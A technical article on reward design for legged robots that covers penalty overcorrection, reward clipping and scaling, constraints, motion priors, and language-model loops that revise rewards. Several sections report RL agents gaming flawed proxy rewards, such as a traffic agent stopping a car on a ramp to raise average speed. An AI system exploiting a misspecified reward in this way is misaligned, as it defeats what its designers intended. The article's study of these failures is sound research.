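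Some penalties also apply to a robot at rest. In *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, Mahankali, Lee and colleagues penalized a four-legged robot for the power it used, including a constant 42 units for the battery. Because this could encourage the robot to end the run early, they added a survival bonus of 200 units per time step. The bonus gives the robot a reason to stay up but not to walk, since a robot that stands for the whole run collects the same bonus.

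Hwangbo and colleagues gave ANYmal a one-time penalty of 1 when its body hit the ground or a joint went past its limit, and they tuned the other weights around that value. The robot could still score higher by falling if that avoided later penalties totaling more than 1.

Penalties can also outweigh the rest of a reward when an engineer reuses it on another robot. In the GitHub discussion *Legged robots stand still despite the rewards*, RainJCloude described using ANYmal's reward for a different four-legged robot, Solo12. After several falls, Solo12 tended to stand still, although the reward encouraged it to follow speed commands. The post doesn't establish the cause. Adding terms to a working reward carries a similar risk. The paper on DrEureka, a system in which a language model writes robot rewards, warns of this risk for safety terms.

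### Clipping and multiplying the reward

The training code legged_gym has a setting that replaces any negative total with zero:

r = max(0, task reward − penalties)

This setting is on by default in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, the documentation for an extended version of the code. It raises negative scores to zero, so no time step can lose points and the robot can't gain by ending the run early. But the robot still scores more by standing than by staggering. In the example, the stagger's score rises from −1.3 to 0, while standing earns 0.74.

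Clipping also weakens the penalties. Once the total for a time step reaches zero, further unwanted movement doesn't lower it, so a robot that earns 2 points for the task and reduces its penalties from 12 points to 4 still scores zero. A robot can also score higher by concentrating bad movement in a few time steps. Suppose it earns 1 task point in each of ten steps and has 5 points of penalties in total. If it spreads the penalties evenly, it keeps 5 points. If it takes them all in one violent step, that step scores 0 instead of −4, and the robot keeps 9. Clipping could also limit the effect of a huge penalty on a rare event, such as the weight of −100 that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz put on joint limits, to the loss of one time step's points.

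Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, multiply the task reward by a factor that shrinks as the penalties grow:

r = r_task · exp(0.02 · r_aux)

The task reward r_task is positive, and r_aux is the sum of the penalties, written as a negative number. The total reward is always positive, so the robot again has no reason to end a run early. Unlike clipping, this form always increases the reward when the robot reduces a penalty. *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) used the same form earlier, with 0.2 in place of 0.02.

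Margolis and Agrawal write that the robot is always rewarded for progress on the task. That is true if the penalties stay the same, but moving usually raises them. If the staggering robot has penalties of 50, it keeps 37 percent of its 1.70 task points, or 0.63. Standing still again earns more, at 0.74, so this form of reward can still make the robot do too little.

Each extra penalty point takes away about 2 percent of the current reward, so penalties matter least when the robot is following its command badly and has little reward to lose. A robot that has just been shoved or given a very different command therefore has less incentive to move gently. This may help it recover, but it may also allow rough movements when the hardware is under the most strain.

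### Changing the reward over time

If penalties mainly stop beginners from learning to walk, engineers can keep them low at first. Hwangbo and colleagues multiplied every cost except the one for the task itself by a factor k, which they updated after each training iteration:

k_next = k^0.997

The value of k started at 0.3 and rose to about 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The paper recommends choosing the starting value by watching the first hundred iterations to see whether the robot tends to stand still. ANYmal learned to run at 1.5 meters per second, 25 percent faster than its previous record.

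Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination*, used a simpler schedule for a four-legged robot with an arm. To speed up learning, they raised the penalties on quantities such as torque linearly from zero over the first 10,000 training steps, then held them constant. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* also raises all its penalties from zero, and reports that training became less sensitive to their exact values. One set of weights worked for every robot in a large generated collection, although the researchers changed four weights for the humanoids to improve their gait.

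Sony AI also found that a penalty on any contact made an early racing agent too cautious but suited a more skilled agent in a later round. Increasing the penalty on a schedule within one training run lets the robot gain skill before it faces the full penalty.

Raising the penalties on a schedule doesn't change their final weights, so it can't change which behavior scores highest at the end. If those weights are so heavy that standing scores higher than the wanted gait, as at a weight of 20 in the five-behavior example, the robot may keep walking only because training doesn't return it to standing. Weak early penalties also favor aggressive gaits, and a local search may keep some features of those gaits after the penalties rise.

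*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) changes when the robot receives its task reward. A robot that follows speed commands has to trade penalties against the task at every step. Here, the robot receives the main reward at the end of a run for being at a target location, so it can choose a gentle way to get there. According to the paper, reducing penalties therefore doesn't work against the main reward. But walking still incurs more penalties than standing, and early in training the robot rarely reaches the target, so it has little incentive to start walking. The researchers had to add a reward at that stage for moving in the right direction.

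### Limits in place of weights

A penalty weight sets a price for unwanted movement, whereas a constraint sets a limit on it. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, looked for the policy that solves this problem:

maximize J(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k

J is the expected reward of policy π, Cₖ is the expected amount of an unwanted quantity, and dₖ is its limit. The reward has three terms, which encourage the robot to follow commands, use little torque and change motor commands smoothly. Eleven constraints cover things such as joint angles, body contact, foot slip and the timing of steps. An engineer who wants the feet to rise at least 10 centimeters can enter that number directly as a limit.

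During training, the algorithm turns the limits back into a score:

J(π) + (1/t) Σ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π))

The logarithm drops steeply as the robot nears a limit and hardly changes when the robot is far inside it. An untrained robot breaks many limits, which would leave the logarithm undefined. The algorithm therefore loosens each broken limit to just above the robot's current level and tightens it as the robot improves, which works like a penalty schedule.

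Kim and colleagues trained seven simulated robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. Of the three reward coefficients, they retuned only the one for torque, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.03 even with a separate correction for the robot's mass. They also changed several limits to suit each robot's size. For the two-legged Atlas, they allowed more foot slip and set the hip range by hand after watching online videos.

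For comparison, the researchers used a 12-term reward tuned for a robot called Raibo on ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. ANYmal C followed commands poorly because the sizes of the terms had changed with the robot. The constrained version transferred well. On Raibo, the constrained version followed commands less accurately, with an error of 0.498 compared with 0.359 for the 12-term reward. Its error fell to 0.367 after the researchers gave it a tracking term similar to the 12-term reward's and retuned its coefficients.

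They also worked through a small example round by round. A simulated robot rewarded only for speed and low torque had three faults: its body touched things, its feet slipped, and it didn't trot. The table shows what happened when they fixed the faults with penalties and then with constraints.

| Method and round | Change | Speed reward | Body contact | Foot slip | Gait error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
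| Start | None | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalties 1 | Contact weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Penalties 2 | Contact weight 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalties 3 | Contact weight 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Penalties 4 | Slip weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| Penalties 5 | Slip weight 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Penalties 6 | Slip weight 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
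| Penalties 7 | Slip weight 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Penalties 8 | Gait weight 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Penalties 9 | Gait weight 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Constraints 1 | Contact limit | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| Constraints 2 | Slip limit | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Constraints 3 | Gait limit | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The sixth penalty round overcorrected mildly. It nearly eliminated slip but lowered the speed reward to 0.78. Neither sequence produced a new fault, but fixing body contact made the feet slip more under both methods, so constraints don't prevent one fix from making another fault worse.

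Constraints can still lead to overcorrection, too. The parameter t sets how sharply the logarithm acts near a limit. With t at 10 instead of the usual 100, the robots stayed far inside their limits and followed commands less well, while at 1,000 they broke some limits. Still, one setting worked for all seven robots, so choosing t is much easier than tuning a dozen weights.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, kept the penalties but had a formula set their weights throughout training. The weight on the main reward is 1 − Δ, and the penalties share a weight of Δ, where

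Δ = min(1, Σ (Rᵢ / τᵢ)²)

Rᵢ is an estimate of a penalty, such as how far the body tilts, and τᵢ is its limit. With a single penalty at half its limit, the main reward has a weight of 0.75. At the limit, the weight is zero, so the robot gets no reward for moving forward.

Researchers used a method called ROGER to train a simulated 60-kilogram robot to walk fast without tilting its body more than about 10 degrees. The robot reached 0.6 meters per second and broke the limit once in 50,000 time steps. With fixed penalties, it reached about 0.3 meters per second and broke the limit three times in 25,000. The paper describes this as a 50 percent improvement, but the speed about doubled. ROGER matched the speed of a robot trained without penalties, so the fixed penalties had roughly halved the robot's speed. Among the other fixed penalty weights the researchers tried, low ones often let the robot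 fall during training and high ones generally made it slower.

The researchers didn't have to tune penalty weights, but they still chose a limit for each penalty and a safety margin for random variation. The method could also fail if the learning rate was too high. The researchers left out a humanoid because it didn't learn to walk with the settings that worked for the other simulated robots.

A real robot trained with ROGER didn't fall in five trials of almost an hour each. It learned short, low steps, which the researchers say help it stay stable while it tries random variations. On a field of raised steps, it failed until they started training from a gait that already lifted the feet higher. The tilt limits seem to have discouraged the robot from lifting its feet as high as it needed to.

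Limits also do little to discourage unwanted movement that stays within them. A simulated four-legged robot called Ant used 58 percent more torque with ROGER than with its standard reward, though still well below the limit. Kim and colleagues' limit allows body contact in 2.5 percent of time steps, or two or three times a second at their control rate. Neither amount is necessarily harmful, but an engineer who cares about every impact would have to limit the force as well.

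Mahankali and colleagues constrain the task reward instead. Their method looks for the policy that uses the least energy among those with the best possible task reward, which rules out standing still if the robot can walk. On flat ground, it earned more task reward than ordinary training with any of the nine energy weights they tried, but at low speeds it used more energy than the best-tuned of these. The method allows any increase in energy use for a slightly better task score. That may be fine if the penalty is meant to save battery, but it would be risky if the penalty protects a gearbox.

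### Fewer patches or easier balancing

In Kim and colleagues' example, the engineer needed three penalties or three constraints, one for each fault. Penalties took more rounds mostly because the engineer had to balance their weights; six of the nine penalty rounds only changed the weight of an existing penalty. The example probably exaggerates the difference, since the researchers designed it to show the advantages of constraints and started each search with a weight that was far too low.

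Designers still have to specify about as many things. Kim and colleagues use three rewards and 11 constraints, for a total of 14 items, the same number as in the longest earlier reward they list. Margolis and Agrawal's reward has 16 terms besides the two for the task. Zhu and colleagues used a penalty schedule but still needed a term for the timing of steps. Without it, the robot bounced and kept falling in one of their tests.

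Hwangbo and colleagues also had to adjust their cost function several times to make ANYmal get up safely after a fall. Designing the rewards for walking took about two days, but teaching the robot to get up took about a week, largely because hard impacts and fast leg swings were difficult to express as costs.

However, constraints can make some later fixes unnecessary. Unlike a penalty, a constraint has almost no effect on the wanted gait's score if that gait satisfies it by a wide margin, so engineers can add limits as a precaution. But the knee-slamming gait from the earlier example would satisfy every existing limit, so the engineer would still need to add a new one.

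### Whether standing still is a nearby behavior

Under the nearest-unblocked claim, a penalized robot switches to the behavior with the next-best score, and that behavior resembles the old one. Standing still can be the next-best score, but it doesn't resemble the old behavior. It also gives up most of the old behavior's benefit, whereas a nearest unblocked strategy keeps that benefit while escaping the penalty.

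Standing still may be close to the policy that training starts from. Hwangbo and colleagues' network sends target positions to the joints, and they note that such a policy "starts as a standing controller". Margolis and Agrawal's robot likewise holds its default pose when the network outputs zero. A robot trained from scratch may therefore end up standing still partly because it starts near that behavior, which fits the result in *RL's Razor* that training tends to stay close to its starting policy.

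Milder overcorrection is closer to what the similarity claim predicts. The robot with fixed tilt penalties walked at half speed, and the one with the heaviest slip penalty lost some of its speed reward but kept moving. These may well be slower versions of the old gaits. But both robots reduced the quantity the engineer wanted to reduce, rather than finding a way around the penalty, and their performance on the task suffered too much as a result.

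An engineer could test whether a robot stands still because standing is close to where its training started or because standing is similar to the penalized gait. The engineer would continue training a fast, sloppy policy under heavy penalties, then train new policies from scratch under the same penalties. If the old policy only slowed down while the new ones stood still, the starting point would be the better explanation.

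## When a patched reward settles, and what makes it fail again

Most of the projects described so far ended with a robot that walked acceptably, possibly because walking robots have a limited number of common faults. If so, engineers working on different robots should end up penalizing much the same things, and a new project could start from a list of most of them.

### Six recent rewards compared

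Six recent rewards for following speed commands give a rough test:

- Seo and colleagues describe nine terms for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.
- Menlo's *Reward Design* lists 13 terms for the humanoid Asimov.
- Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026), in *Around the World*, use 18 terms for MiNI-Q, a 270-gram four-legged robot that can walk either way up.
- Stasica, Bick and colleagues (2025), in *Bridge the Gap*, use 13 terms for a Unitree Go2, a larger four-legged robot, on a bouncing footbridge.
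- Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, use 21 terms for a trotting Go2, as a baseline for their own method.
- Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, use four terms for ANYmal and other robots.

The table groups the terms by what they measure, regardless of whether the reward adds or subtracts points for it. Some terms could fit in more than one row, so the counts are approximate.

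| Quantity | G1 and T1 | Asimov | MiNI-Q | Go2 on bridge | Go2 trotting | ANYmal and others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following commands | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| Body tilt | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 5 |
| Changes in motor commands | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 5 |
| Foot height or time in the air | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 5 |
| Speed of rolling and pitching | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 4 |
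| Joint pose | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | 4 |
| Torque or energy | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | 4 |
| Collisions | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | 4 |
| Falling or staying up | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | | 3 |
| Joint acceleration | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |
| Joint limits | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |
| Hard footfalls | | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |
| Foot slip | | | ✓ | | ✓ | | 2 |
| Body height | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
| Gait timing or symmetry | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
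| Angular momentum | | ✓ | | | ✓ | | 2 |

Eight more quantities each appear in only one reward. The reward shared by the G1 and T1 penalizes crossed feet and feet that aren't parallel, and Asimov's penalizes stumbling. MiNI-Q's reward has terms for joint speed, the direction its feet point and flipping over. The reward for the Go2 on the bridge has a term for vertical speed, and the reward for the trotting Go2 has one for sideways speed.

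No penalty appears in all six rewards, but 16 of the 24 quantities appear in at least two. Five of the six rewards measure body tilt, abrupt changes in motor commands and how the feet lift.

Some of the gaps matter less than they seem, because engineers can prevent a fault without penalizing it. Seo and colleagues end a run if anything except the feet touches the ground, so they don't need a collision penalty. Bjelonic and colleagues' controller stops pushing a joint toward its limit as the joint gets there. MiNI-Q's joints rotate freely, so its reward limits only their speed and torque.

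Engineers also copy each other's rewards, so the overlap doesn't show that they discovered the same faults independently. Stasica and colleagues took their terms and weights from an earlier paper. Six of their penalty weights, including those on vertical speed and joint acceleration, match a 2021 reward that *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* used as a baseline for another four-legged robot. Menlo drew heavily on open-source humanoid rewards, and Xing and colleagues adapted Unitree's. The copying is still some evidence that these lists work, since engineers would presumably abandon a list that kept producing bad gaits.

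The weights vary far more than the penalized quantities do. The weight on squared torque is 10 for MiNI-Q and 0.0002 for the Go2 on the bridge. Most of that difference probably reflects the robots' sizes. The maximum torque of a MiNI-Q motor, about 0.18 newton-meters, results in a penalty of 0.32 points, and a Go2 motor would have to produce about 40 newton-meters for the same penalty. So engineers seem able to reuse a list of quantities, but they still have to choose from it and set the weights for each robot.

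### Fewer penalties and better simulators

Seo and colleagues keep their reward short by adding a term only when necessary for training. The reward they describe has fewer than ten terms, as claimed, if the penalties that keep the torso upright count as one. They used nearly the same reward for both humanoids and for three learning algorithms. But other parts of the training also shape the gait. They use symmetry augmentation to encourage the robots to move their left and right sides alike, and they raise the penalties as the robots learn to stay up longer.

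Bjelonic and colleagues say a more accurate simulator let them use a four-term reward. They hold the robot's body in the air, swing its joints at gradually increasing frequencies for 20 to 60 seconds, and record the movement. They then run 4,096 simulated copies with different values for each joint's inertia, damping, friction and bias, and for a delay that all the joints share. An evolutionary search finds the values that best reproduce the recording, 49 of them for a robot with 12 joints.

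After that, their reward needs only terms for following commands, energy use, collisions and how fast the feet hit the ground. They tested the approach on three main robots and used it on ten more. ANYmal's cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance, was 32 percent lower than with earlier methods.

This suggests that some penalties compensate for errors in the simulator. Bjelonic and colleagues write that engineers often adjust the reward repeatedly when the real robot behaves differently from the simulated one. Those adjustments can leave the simulator error in place, as with the overestimated friction described earlier.

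Menlo similarly concluded that reward changes alone weren't enough to make Asimov's policy work on the real robot. The policy also needed the changes to its sensor readings described earlier and more accurate models of the motors and timing. This is a developer's account rather than a controlled comparison. Asimov's reward still has 13 terms, including a penalty for foot forces above about 350 newtons and a reward for time the feet spend in the air, which discourages shuffling.

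Accurate motor models don't always lead to short rewards. Flores Alvarez and colleagues fitted a motor model that cut the average error in MiNI-Q's simulated joint angles from about 0.49 radians to less than 0.03. Their reward still had 18 terms, some of which may be unnecessary.

### Limiting the search to approved motion

Penalties rule out bad movements one at a time. Engineers can instead give the robot examples of good movement and reward it for imitating them.

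In 2022, *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* did this with 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German shepherd. The researchers trained a second neural network, called a discriminator, to tell the dog's movements from the robot's. From two consecutive states, it learns to output D = 1 for the dog and D = −1 for the robot. The robot's reward for style is

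r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

The robot earns 1 point for a movement that the discriminator classifies as the dog's and 0 for one that it classifies as the robot's. The style reward has a weight of 0.65 and the task reward 0.35. The researchers compared this combined reward with the 2021 reward, which has 13 style terms, and with the task reward alone.

| Reward | Speed when commanded to go 0.4 m/s | Speed when commanded to go 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at four speeds |
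|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.42 | 1.61 | 5.18–14.03 |
| Task and 13 style terms | 0.41 | 1.67 | 1.37–1.54 |
| Task and dog motion | 0.36 | 1.52 | 0.93–1.12 |

The task-only policy, which vibrated violently, matched the commanded speed best at three of the four speeds. As in the five-behavior example, the unwanted behavior was the best way to do the task. The policy trained on dog motion was a little less accurate but used much less energy and worked on the real robot.

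With a style reward, the optimizer can still move to the next-best behavior, but that behavior has to resemble the dog's movement to score well. *PALo* (2025), another paper on four-legged robots, also argues for motion data, on the grounds that overly complex rewards can themselves lead to unnatural movement when robots exploit their loopholes.

Reference motions work for complicated movements too. Seo and colleagues rewarded a G1 for following recorded human motion, with only light penalties, and the real robot completed a dance lasting more than two minutes.

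But a recording of good movement has no information about some of the things that can go wrong in a robot. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, built an 89-centimeter robot version of Disney's animated snowman. Its reward has 23 terms, about half of them for following artists' animations. In early experiments, the small motors in Olaf's neck often overheated under its heavy head. The researchers gave the policy the motor temperatures as inputs and penalized it whenever

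dT/dt > γ(T_max − T)

Here T is the temperature, T_max is its limit, and γ is a positive constant. The permitted heating rate is high while the motors are cool and falls to zero at the limit. The reward also penalizes contact between the feet, and it penalizes sudden changes in their vertical speed to make the footsteps quieter. So reference motions can replace many style penalties, but a new robot may still need penalties that protect its hardware.

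Reference data can also produce a gait that works well only in simulation. Xing and colleagues recorded a simulated Go2 driven by a controller that plans half a second ahead, then used the recordings to train a policy with adversarial motion priors. The policy followed a speed command more accurately in simulation than one trained on the 21-term reward, but the real robot shuffled its feet along the ground when running it.

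Xing and colleagues' own method adds no penalties to the reward. It uses an off-policy learning algorithm, which stores past experience and can learn from experience that another controller produced. They filled a quarter of this memory with recordings of another controller trotting, and rewarded the robot only for matching the commanded speed and for moving forward. The simulated Go2 learned to trot in all five training runs, and the gait also worked on the real robot. Without the recordings, the robot trained on the same reward vibrated its legs and earned a similar total score. When the researchers replaced the trotting recordings with bounding ones, the robot learned to bound.

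### Changing the learning algorithm

A patched reward can fail when an engineer changes only the algorithm. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated G1 with PPO and with FastTD3. PPO, the usual choice for legged robots, learns only from fresh experience, while FastTD3 also reuses stored experience. They started with a reward tuned for PPO, then strengthened the penalties to suit FastTD3.

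| Reward | Gait with PPO | Gait with FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for PPO | Natural | Abrupt arm movements |
| Stronger penalties | Too slow | Smooth |

This is a case of reopening, because the reward that had settled under PPO produced an obvious fault under FastTD3. The stronger penalties fixed that fault but led to overcorrection when used with PPO again. The comparison covers one robot and relies on how the gaits look.

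It also doesn't show which algorithm optimized the reward better. If FastTD3's gait with abrupt arm movements earned more reward than PPO's natural one, PPO had missed a higher-scoring but unwanted gait. If it earned less, FastTD3 had got stuck on a lower-scoring gait, and a stronger optimizer might have avoided the problem. Comparing the two gaits' scores under the first reward would settle this.

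Xing and colleagues also had to change a reward to suit the algorithm. They retuned Unitree's weights for off-policy training and found that off-policy algorithms, unlike PPO, learned to walk only with an extra reward for moving forward.

Later in 2025, Seo and colleagues reported that their short reward worked with PPO, FastTD3 and a third algorithm, FastSAC. This suggests that a reward can be less sensitive to the choice of algorithm, but they had also changed the training. FastTD3 tries new movements by adding random noise to its commands. They had found a maximum noise level of 0.4 helpful in their earlier work but used 0.05 in the later one. The lower noise or the gradual increase in penalties may have helped as much as the shorter reward.

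### Making the optimizer more capable

Arbital's general prediction is about growing capability, not switching algorithms. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested it more directly, using the nine flawed rewards mentioned earlier for simulated traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. The researchers varied capability by changing network size, training time, how finely the agent could control its actions, and how accurate its observations were. Most comparisons varied network size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

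In four of the five cases of reward hacking, true performance dropped sharply at a certain network size while the proxy reward rose. In one case, the goal was short journeys but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged a car from a ramp onto a highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the car on the ramp was stuck. The other three sharp drops came from a proxy that penalized lane changes too little, one that measured speed only near the merge, and one that left out the political costs of pandemic policy.

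Errors in the weights did less harm than errors in what the reward measured. Four of the nine rewards measured the right things with the wrong weights, and only one of these led to worse performance as the networks grew. The other five measured the wrong things or covered too small an area, and four of those did. The sample is small, but the result fits the example of the knee-slamming gait, where new weights can't make up for a missing measurement.

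A reward that holds up under one increase in capability may fail under another. An Atari reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement caused no drop in true performance when the networks were made larger, but when training was extended under a reward with this flaw, true performance rose and then fell. Early agreement between the proxy and the true reward didn't rule out failure either, since the two were positively correlated in most of the cases where true performance fell.

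None of these tasks involved a legged robot, and the researchers made the rewards flawed on purpose, so we can't use the results to estimate how often patched walking rewards would fail. The results do show that the same reward can work well up to some level of capability and then suddenly stop working, as Arbital predicts.

### New robots, new ground and new gaits

A new robot can have faults that an older robot's reward doesn't cover. Menlo, for example, uses stronger stability penalties for Asimov because its stance is narrow. Flores Alvarez and colleagues subtract 10 points each time MiNI-Q flips between upright and upside down. Most four-legged robots don't need this penalty, because ending up upside down counts as a fall. But neither source describes what the robot did without these penalties, so they may be precautions rather than responses to observed faults. Olaf's overheating neck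 is a clearer case, because the fault appeared before the penalty.

New terrain can require a change to an existing reward term. Stasica and colleagues penalized deviations from a set body height. On a bridge that moves up and down, body height could be measured from the bridge or from the ground below, so they trained policies with each version. The two versions performed about equally well in simulation.

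When the simulated bridge moved, a policy trained on a rigid bridge drifted so far sideways that it would have fallen off in less than ten seconds. Policies trained on the moving bridge mostly walked straight. Changing the training conditions and redefining one term was enough here, without a new penalty.

A new gait was harder to get. Stasica and colleagues wanted the Go2 to pronk, or leap with all four feet at once, so they penalized it whenever some feet were on the ground and others were in the air. The robot could also avoid that penalty by keeping all four feet on the ground. With the resulting policy, it did this 40 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a policy with no gait penalty. The rest of the time, its gait resembled a trot, and it never had all four feet in the air.

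At full weight, the penalty would have subtracted about 0.3 points per time step from this policy's reward, while following commands could add as much as 3. A heavier penalty might have led the policy to stand still. The researchers trained each policy only once, so the result could also be due to chance.

Other tests changed the speed or added disturbances. The policy trained on dog motion followed speeds that weren't in its recordings. But Xing and colleagues found that mixing recordings made at very different commanded speeds didn't always preserve a clean gait. Seo and colleagues shoved their simulated humanoids every one to three seconds instead of every five to ten. FastSAC and FastTD3 still learned to follow commands, but PPO struggled with the same reward.

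### Three reasons a reward can look settled

Further rounds may reveal no new fault because no bad behavior the robot can reach scores higher than the wanted gait. But training may also have missed a bad behavior that does score higher, or the tests may have missed a fault the policy already has.

An engineer can check whether training missed a bad gait by keeping the reward fixed and training again with other algorithms, larger networks, more time and different random numbers. If a bad gait turns up with a higher score, the earlier training had missed it. Xing and colleagues' two-term reward probably looks settled because training missed a bad gait. Vibrating and trotting earn similar scores, so the reward does little to favor the trot, and the recordings lead training to it. The researchers expect the recordings' influence to weaken as training continues, and early experiments on the Go2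 were consistent with this but not conclusive. If they are right, longer training alone could make the robot lose its good gait.

An engineer can check the tests by keeping the policy fixed and measuring more things, such as motor temperature, contact force and noise, preferably on the real robot. Olaf's overheating was discovered in experiments, and the Go2's shuffling appeared only on hardware.

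Engineers can also automatically compare each new policy with an older one that people have approved. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tried three detectors that measured how differently the two policies acted in the same situations. On a scale where 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect, the detectors scored between 45 and 89 percent across five tests, and each scored below 60 percent on at least one. An engineer therefore couldn't rely on any one of these detectors to catch every new fault.

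If neither check finds a fault, it is more likely that few bad behaviors outscore the wanted gait. The short rewards are the best evidence for this. If many bad gaits could outscore a good one, a four-term reward probably wouldn't work on a range of robots, nor would a nine-term reward work with three algorithms. But both projects also restricted what the robots could do or what reward they could get for it. For example, if Seo and colleagues let a run continue after a knee touched the ground, their humanoids might learn to crawl, and the reward might then need a collision penalty.

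## How language models revise robot rewards

Robot rewards are short programs, which language models write well. Since 2023, researchers have used these models to do the engineer's work of repeatedly writing a reward, reading the training results and revising it. An automated search can train 40 policies where a person might train a handful, so it could be much better at finding the penalties a robot needs. It may also find more rewards that produce good training results but bad behavior, because many of these systems revise rewards without seeing how the robot moves.

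### From a task description to a revised reward

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the loop that most of these systems share. A language model reads a task description, and often the simulator's source code, then writes several candidate rewards in Python. The system discards candidates that don't run, trains a policy on each of the others, and measures how well each policy performs. It keeps the best candidate, gives the model a report on it, and asks for a new batch.

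The selection score determines which candidate to keep, and it must be calculated the same way for every candidate. A candidate's own reward can't serve as this score, because doubling all its weights would double the total without changing the behavior.

In one round from the paper, the model wrote eight rewards for training a simulated robot arm to press a button. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89 percent of the time, while the one trained on the worst never succeeded. The system kept the best reward and gave the model a record of how the points for each part of it, such as reaching and pressing, had changed during training. All eight rewards came from the same model and the same instructions, so much of the improvement can come from picking the best of a batch rather than from revision.

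Two early systems, Eureka and Text2Reward, revise rewards using different feedback. Eureka needs a predefined task score, which it gives to the model along with the value of each reward term over training. In the interactive version of Text2Reward, which doesn't rank its rewards, a person watches videos of the trained policy and types comments, and the model uses them to rewrite the reward.

Text2Reward's interactive loop patches rewards much as an engineer does, in response to a behavior that somebody saw and disliked. Eureka's loop instead revises rewards to raise a score. If a robot drags a leg and the score doesn't depend on how the legs move, the loop doesn't select against the dragging. The language model may still include a penalty for it, but the search doesn't favor rewards that keep that penalty.

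A language model given only training figures can still fix a fault that the reward already measures. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended Eureka to real robots and includes a complete round of revision for a task in which a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to balance on a yoga ball. GPT-4 wrote a reward with three terms, read the training figures, and wrote a new version.

| | First reward | Revised reward |
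|---|---|---|
| Weight on keeping the body high | 1 | 2 |
| Weight on keeping the feet near the top of the ball | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on the penalty for abrupt motor commands | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Length of a run late in training, in time steps | 238 | 904 |
| Average change in commands per time step | 3.0 | 1.8 |

(The last row comes from dividing the logged penalty by its weight and by the length of the run.)

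With a heavier penalty on jerky movement, the robot stayed on the ball almost four times as long and moved about 40 percent less abruptly. GPT-4 had also replaced the all-or-nothing height term with a smoother one, which may explain part of the improvement. By the end of the search, GPT-4 had raised the penalty's weight to 1 and added a penalty on large motor commands. Nobody had to watch the robot during the search, but the concern about jerky movement came from people, who had included penalties on "jittery or fast actions that may burn out the motors" in their instructions.

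### Six methods under the same conditions

Researchers have proposed many variations on this loop, usually testing them with their own tasks and training code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, presents BIRD, a benchmark that puts 14 methods into one program and compares six of them. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained up to 40 policies, in up to five rounds of eight candidates, except that CARD trained only four.

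Of the 21 simulated tasks, ten used a robot arm, five used simple bodies such as a one-legged hopper, four had a robot care for a patient, and two used a humanoid.

| Method | How it picks a winner | What it tells the model | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Task score | Score and the value of each reward term | The best reward |
| R* | Task score | Score and the value of each reward term | The best reward, and parts of others to recombine |
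| RF-Agent | Task score | Score and the value of each reward term | A branching tree of past rewards |
| REvolve | Task score | Score and the value of each reward term | Several separate populations of rewards |
| CARD | No ranking, with one reward per round | Score, reward terms and example runs | One reward |
| RDA | A model rates images of the robot | Rating and a written critique | The best reward |

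For the robot arm, the task score was whether the arm succeeded. For the other tasks, it was the total under the reference reward, which comes with the simulator and is never shown to the model writing the candidates.

REvolve did best on three of the four task groups and trailed RDA on the humanoid tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest by a clear margin. REvolve was designed to use people's video comparisons and written critiques, but the benchmark replaced this feedback with the task score, so human feedback can't explain its lead.

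The researchers also tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the model the last four turns of its work;
- summarizing the feedback;
- using task success as the selection score;
- evaluating each policy at the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward.

With 30 choices tested, about one might look helpful by chance, so this short list may include a choice that doesn't help. Adding an analysis of the robot's behavior to the prompt showed no clear benefit, but the study measured benefit by benchmark score. If the analysis had led the model to fix an ugly gait that scored well, the score would not have reflected the improvement.

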